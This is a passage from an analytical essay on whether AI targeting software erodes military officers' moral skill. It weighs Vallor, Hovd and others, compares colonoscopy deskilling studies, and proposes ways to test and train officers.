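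- **Authorization:** people stop judging for themselves because an authority has approved the act. Güneysu expects a system with a record of success to become such an authority.
- **Routinization:** the work consists of small repeated tasks, so nobody reaches a moment at which to ask whether it should happen.
- **Dehumanization:** victims lose their individual identity, in this case by becoming numbers.

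This is a plausible account of how a headquarters could stop asking moral questions, but Güneysu's evidence from Gaza is weak. He cites reports of hasty approvals and examples of soldiers' behaviour, such as mocking civilians and filming a demolition as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. He doesn't show that the soldiers in such films had used targeting software. Anger after the Hamas attack of October 2023 could also explain the cruelty, even if the soldiers had lost no moral skill. Güneysu himself mentions the army's culture, its rules of engagement and the great imbalance of power, and says only further research can establish how much of the dehumanization came from AI.

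### Whether only war can teach an officer

Hovd (2023), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, criticizes Vallor in *Tools of war and virtue*. He quotes her 2015 article, which holds that soldiers can acquire the military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. Hovd objects that this makes military virtue a separate kind of moral thinking, with nothing in common with civilian courage and honesty. If military courage is simply courage in a military setting, a decent person already has much of what a new situation requires and mainly has to learn what is going on.

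Hovd opens with a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching a route on the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats. She was acting as a lookout for the Taliban, which, as Scharre understood the law, made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, even when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. They seem unlikely to have learned this restraint by practising on similar cases. Hovd makes the same point about Hugh Thompson, the pilot who intervened at My Lai and one of Vallor's own examples. Thompson's family in Georgia valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church, so he could have learned to act as he did outside combat as well as in it.

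Hovd adds that most soldiers see too little combat to build a virtue from it alone. This is a strong objection, because if virtue came only from combat, an army at peace for twenty years would have no virtuous officers, with or without AI. He also warns that if only people with experience of war could judge military conduct, Congress would be unfit to oversee the armed forces. That argument is weaker, because hospital boards oversee surgeons without being able to operate.

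Vallor could give up the claim about war and keep much of her argument. Scharre's team and Thompson faced wrongs that almost anyone would recognise, but in the farmhouse case, a kind lieutenant may not know that eight parked cars can mean a funeral, or that an estimate of exactly three deaths deserves suspicion. Hovd allows that new technology may demand new practical skills but treats them as separate from knowing right from wrong. In targeting they are hard to separate, because an officer who misreads the screen doesn't see that anything is wrong. Upbringing probably does much to prevent a massacre, but judging proportionality also takes practice with similar cases.

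### When the army changes and the officer doesn't

Hovd sees the greater danger in institutions. He argues that a skill depends on its surroundings, so a change in those surroundings can make a skilled person less able. For example, the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet in 1951, and to 16 feet in 1964. This made very tall players such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain less dominant, although their height and training had not changed.

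Technology can change an army in a similar way by letting it do much more of what it already did. Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that strikes on enemy leaders were nothing new, since American aircraft had carried them out in the Second World War. Hovd replies that Koh considers each strike by itself and leaves out the people who live for years under armed aircraft. No single operator can see the harm that the whole campaign does to them.

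If an officer approves ten strikes, each with a 2 per cent chance of killing a family, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) that no family dies. The officer may reasonably think of such deaths as rare accidents. But a command that approves 5,000 strikes with the same risk should expect to kill about 100 families. The officer's work hasn't changed, but the scale of the killing calls for a new moral judgement that only the people at the top of the command can make.

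For this reason Hovd expects deskilling more among senior leaders than among operators. His view fits reporting on Gaza and Minab, where senior people set the limits and timetables. "Deskilling" is an odd word for it, though, because leaders who fail to grasp a new scale of action may never have had the skill to do so.

Hovd is also fairly unconcerned about moral knowledge moving from people into procedures and software design, provided the institution as a whole keeps it. For example, a rule that requires a recent image of every building preserves some of what a careful analyst knows. But institutions also lose knowledge, sometimes faster than people do. Central Command lost most of its civilian-harm team through a policy change before the war in which the team's knowledge might have mattered.

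### Objections to the word "deskilling"

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2023), Guha and Galliott agree that the question is important but doubt that "deskilling" is the right concept for answering it. They have good reason to doubt this, because while a factory owner can find out how many machinists can still cut a gear by hand, there is no agreed measure of moral skill. That makes it hard to establish that officers have less of it than they used to.

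Guha and Galliott also object that writers treat "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same figure. In ordinary usage, a warrior seeks honour in combat, while a soldier serves in a disciplined organisation under the law. Moving officers from the battlefield to a screen is a serious loss if they need a warrior's virtues. But they can practise many of a soldier's virtues at headquarters, for example by writing honest files, so if those are the virtues they need, the greater danger is software that writes the files for them.

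Their remaining objection is that the worry relies on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. This objection is weaker against decision-support systems, which armies already use. Güneysu responds to it by noting that researchers have described deskilling in other occupations, including nursing. He also rejects ethicist Nigel Biggar's suggestion that AI will leave soldiers "differently skilled", since a less skilled person is also differently skilled. Both replies make moral deskilling more plausible, but they aren't evidence that it has happened to officers.

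### Moral injury as damage to character

Keeping officers close to killing puts them at risk of moral injury. Cappuccio and colleagues, in *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), ask whether armed forces ought to replace soldiers with machines to spare them this. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character as well as a psychological problem, and hold that a just society has a duty to prevent it. They compare it with the opposite risk, moral deskilling. Soldiers who leave the killing to machines may never develop the virtues, so an army that reduces one risk may increase the other.

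Distress alone doesn't show that someone's character has worsened. The Reaper pilot who couldn't watch a boy gather his father's remains was distressed because his compassion was intact. His character would have worsened if he had protected himself by ceasing to care. Armies should therefore treat the distress without trying to make people incapable of feeling it.

Officers who ratify recommendations may suffer both deskilling and moral injury. An officer with 17 seconds for each target gets almost no practice in judgement, but still gives the approval and may learn a month later that a child was in the house. Giving the officer more time for each target would reduce both harms, because the officer would get more practice and would probably approve fewer regrettable strikes.

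### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

No published study seems to have tested the same officers before and after they started using targeting software. The West Point experiment compared cadets with civilians and didn't follow either group over time. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

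*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648.

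A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table compares the experienced doctors in the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means the doctors' odds of finding a growth without AI were lower after they had worked with it than before.

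| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked without AI | On days when it was switched off | After its removal |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

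The Polish decline may have causes other than lost skill. Professor Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors may have been busier and more tired in the later period, since the study includes 1,382 examinations from that period, counting those with AI, and 795 from the earlier one. The patients also changed somewhat, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors probably missed mostly the less dangerous growths.

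The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after the AI was removed. The final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate in a model that allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

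Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. A decline might therefore last only as long as doctors keep switching between working with AI and working without it. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes moved less over the screen when the AI was on, which may help explain the decline. A temporary decline would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI, but much less so for an army, because a headquarters uses its software every day until the network fails or an enemy jams it, and the officers then have to work without it immediately.

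Doctors who learn with AI may do better than people expect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with it later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study of doctors who used AI, calls the results a "reassuring signal". The doctors' detection without AI had not declined, although doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons. A marker on the screen can teach a beginner where to look. By analogy, a lieutenant who has never planned a strike by hand might learn something from good software, and Vallor's argument makes little allowance for this.

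### From finding growths to judging strikes

Part of moral skill is perceptual, like noticing a flat growth on a bowel wall. An analyst who spots a washing line or a playground, signs that civilians may be nearby, is also searching a busy picture for something easy to miss. If AI makes doctors' eyes travel less across an image, it could do the same to analysts' eyes, and the Polish study gives armies a reason to check.

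The comparison with colonoscopy applies to noticing a detail, such as a family's washing near a launcher, but not to deciding what to do about it. A doctor who finds an adenoma knows why it matters and what to do, and a laboratory can confirm the finding within days. An officer who notices the washing still has to judge how much the family's presence should count against striking the launcher, care about the answer and perhaps contradict a colonel, and no laboratory can check any of this. The colonoscopy studies didn't measure these abilities, so they aren't evidence that AI makes people less compassionate or less brave.

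Moral skill might last longer than a doctor's skill at spotting adenomas, because people practise it throughout their lives, not only at work. A lieutenant can practise honesty and patience with friends, soldiers and children. If Hovd is right that military virtues are ordinary virtues in a particular setting, that practice carries over to some extent. But an army would find it harder to notice a decline, because it has no measure of how well its officers weigh civilian lives, whereas a hospital can track its detection rate.

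### Measuring an officer's character

The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham has tried to measure the character of more than 240 junior British officers. A study of this size can give an army a baseline. But to learn whether targeting software weakens moral skill, researchers would have to test the same officers again after some years of using it and compare them with officers who had not used it.

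They would also need the right test. An officer given a written dilemma already knows that there is a problem, so in the terms of the model that Kuennen borrows, the dilemma can test judgement but not sensitivity. An officer could write an excellent answer about a farmhouse with a family inside and still overlook the washing line in a real image. Asking officers to describe their own character is no better, since most of those who spoke to Wong and Gerras began by denying that they had ever made a false report.

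A better test would plant errors in some of the files, such as signs of civilians or an image much older than its label. Researchers could then count how many the officers caught and how many they reported. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in either rate by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 385 of these files in each round, or roughly ten per officer for 40 officers. A real study would need more, because answers from the same officer tend to resemble each other.

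An army could also model a test on the Polish hospitals, switching off the software on randomly chosen days of an exercise and comparing the staff's unaided work from year to year. This would show whether they still notice what they used to notice. It is harder to test whether they would speak up at the risk of losing a promotion, since people behave well when they suspect someone is watching.

### What officer education could do

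Kuennen complains that the Pentagon has focused its education effort on senior leaders, product managers and developers, as if the ethical risk were all in the technology. He wants training for future commanders to begin before they are commissioned. They would discuss hard cases at length, practise making decisions with AI tools, and be regularly reminded of the principles they have promised to follow. The practice could range from talking through a scenario to a large exercise in which the AI fails and commanders have to deal with the moral consequences.

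He thinks poorly of online courses in which people click through slides, and his view is supported by squads that sent one soldier to take the same course nine times. Most of his evidence for the alternatives comes from outside the armed forces. For discussions, he cites classroom research which found that they work best when students speak at length and answer open questions. For reminders, he cites work by the Oxford Character Project. Neither source involves officers reviewing lists of targets.

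Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, recommend prudence and a companion virtue they call good and proper storytelling. They also think fear can help people understand what is at stake when armies use AI. Storytelling matters for officers who work from scores and coordinates because they may know a strike only through what others tell them afterwards. A young officer learns different things from "one launcher destroyed" and "one launcher destroyed, and the mourners next door spent the night in a field", though both reports can be true.

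Such stories would fit naturally in a debriefing after each operation. The debriefing should include cases where a launcher escaped because somebody hesitated, or officers will learn that holding fire is always safe. A vivid account of one mistake can also make a reliable system look dangerous, so staff who hear about a farmer killed by mistake should also hear how many similar recommendations were wrong, such as 3 of 200.

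Ringquist and Thompson want staff to learn the army's planning methods both with and without AI. Besides a moral reason, they give a practical one: officers will sometimes have to plan without the software. They also say that AI multiplies a soldier's ability, so a soldier with none gains nothing from it. This is true of a tool that answers an officer's questions, but less true of one that produces a finished list of targets, because good and poor officers may approve much the same targets unless the list is wrong.

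None of these methods seems to have been the subject of a published test on officers who use targeting software. The evidence behind them varies:

| Proposal | Made by | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion of hard cases | Kuennen | Classroom research on discussion |
| Regular moral reminders | Kuennen | Research on character outside targeting |
| Exercises in which AI fails | Kuennen | Argument from how people learn |
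| Planning with and without AI | Ringquist and Thompson | Mixed results from colonoscopy |
| Truthful storytelling | Syse and Cook | Philosophical argument |

### Practice on real targets

Vallor doubts that war games or simulators carry enough moral weight to produce virtue. She would rather automate only the tasks that people consistently do very badly, and leave officers enough other decisions to learn from. But her own distinction between skill and virtue weakens her objection to simulators. A simulator might not make an officer care about the family, but it could teach an officer who already cares to notice them.

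Under her alternative, an army reserves some decisions for officers so that they can practise. If software makes fewer mistakes than people do, the army will kill people who would otherwise have lived. Hospitals face a similar problem with trainee surgeons, and they deal with it by having an experienced surgeon in the room.

An army could do much the same by training officers with the answer-first method from the aircraft experiment. On a few files each day, the officer would write down a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and a second reviewer would examine any disagreement before anyone approved a strike. Ten files a day, at six minutes each, would take an hour. The targets would be real, which meets part of Vallor's objection to simulators, and nobody would lose the protection of the software's advice. The written decisions would also give the army a record of whether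 its officers were getting better or worse.

An officer can learn to identify trucks by comparing answers with the software, but can't learn to judge proportionality that way, because a casualty estimate doesn't settle whether the deaths are excessive. To learn that, the officer needs to talk the case over with a commander who has made such decisions and seen the results. Armies still have these commanders, but a captain who planned strikes largely by hand in 2016 may be a colonel today and could retire within ten years.
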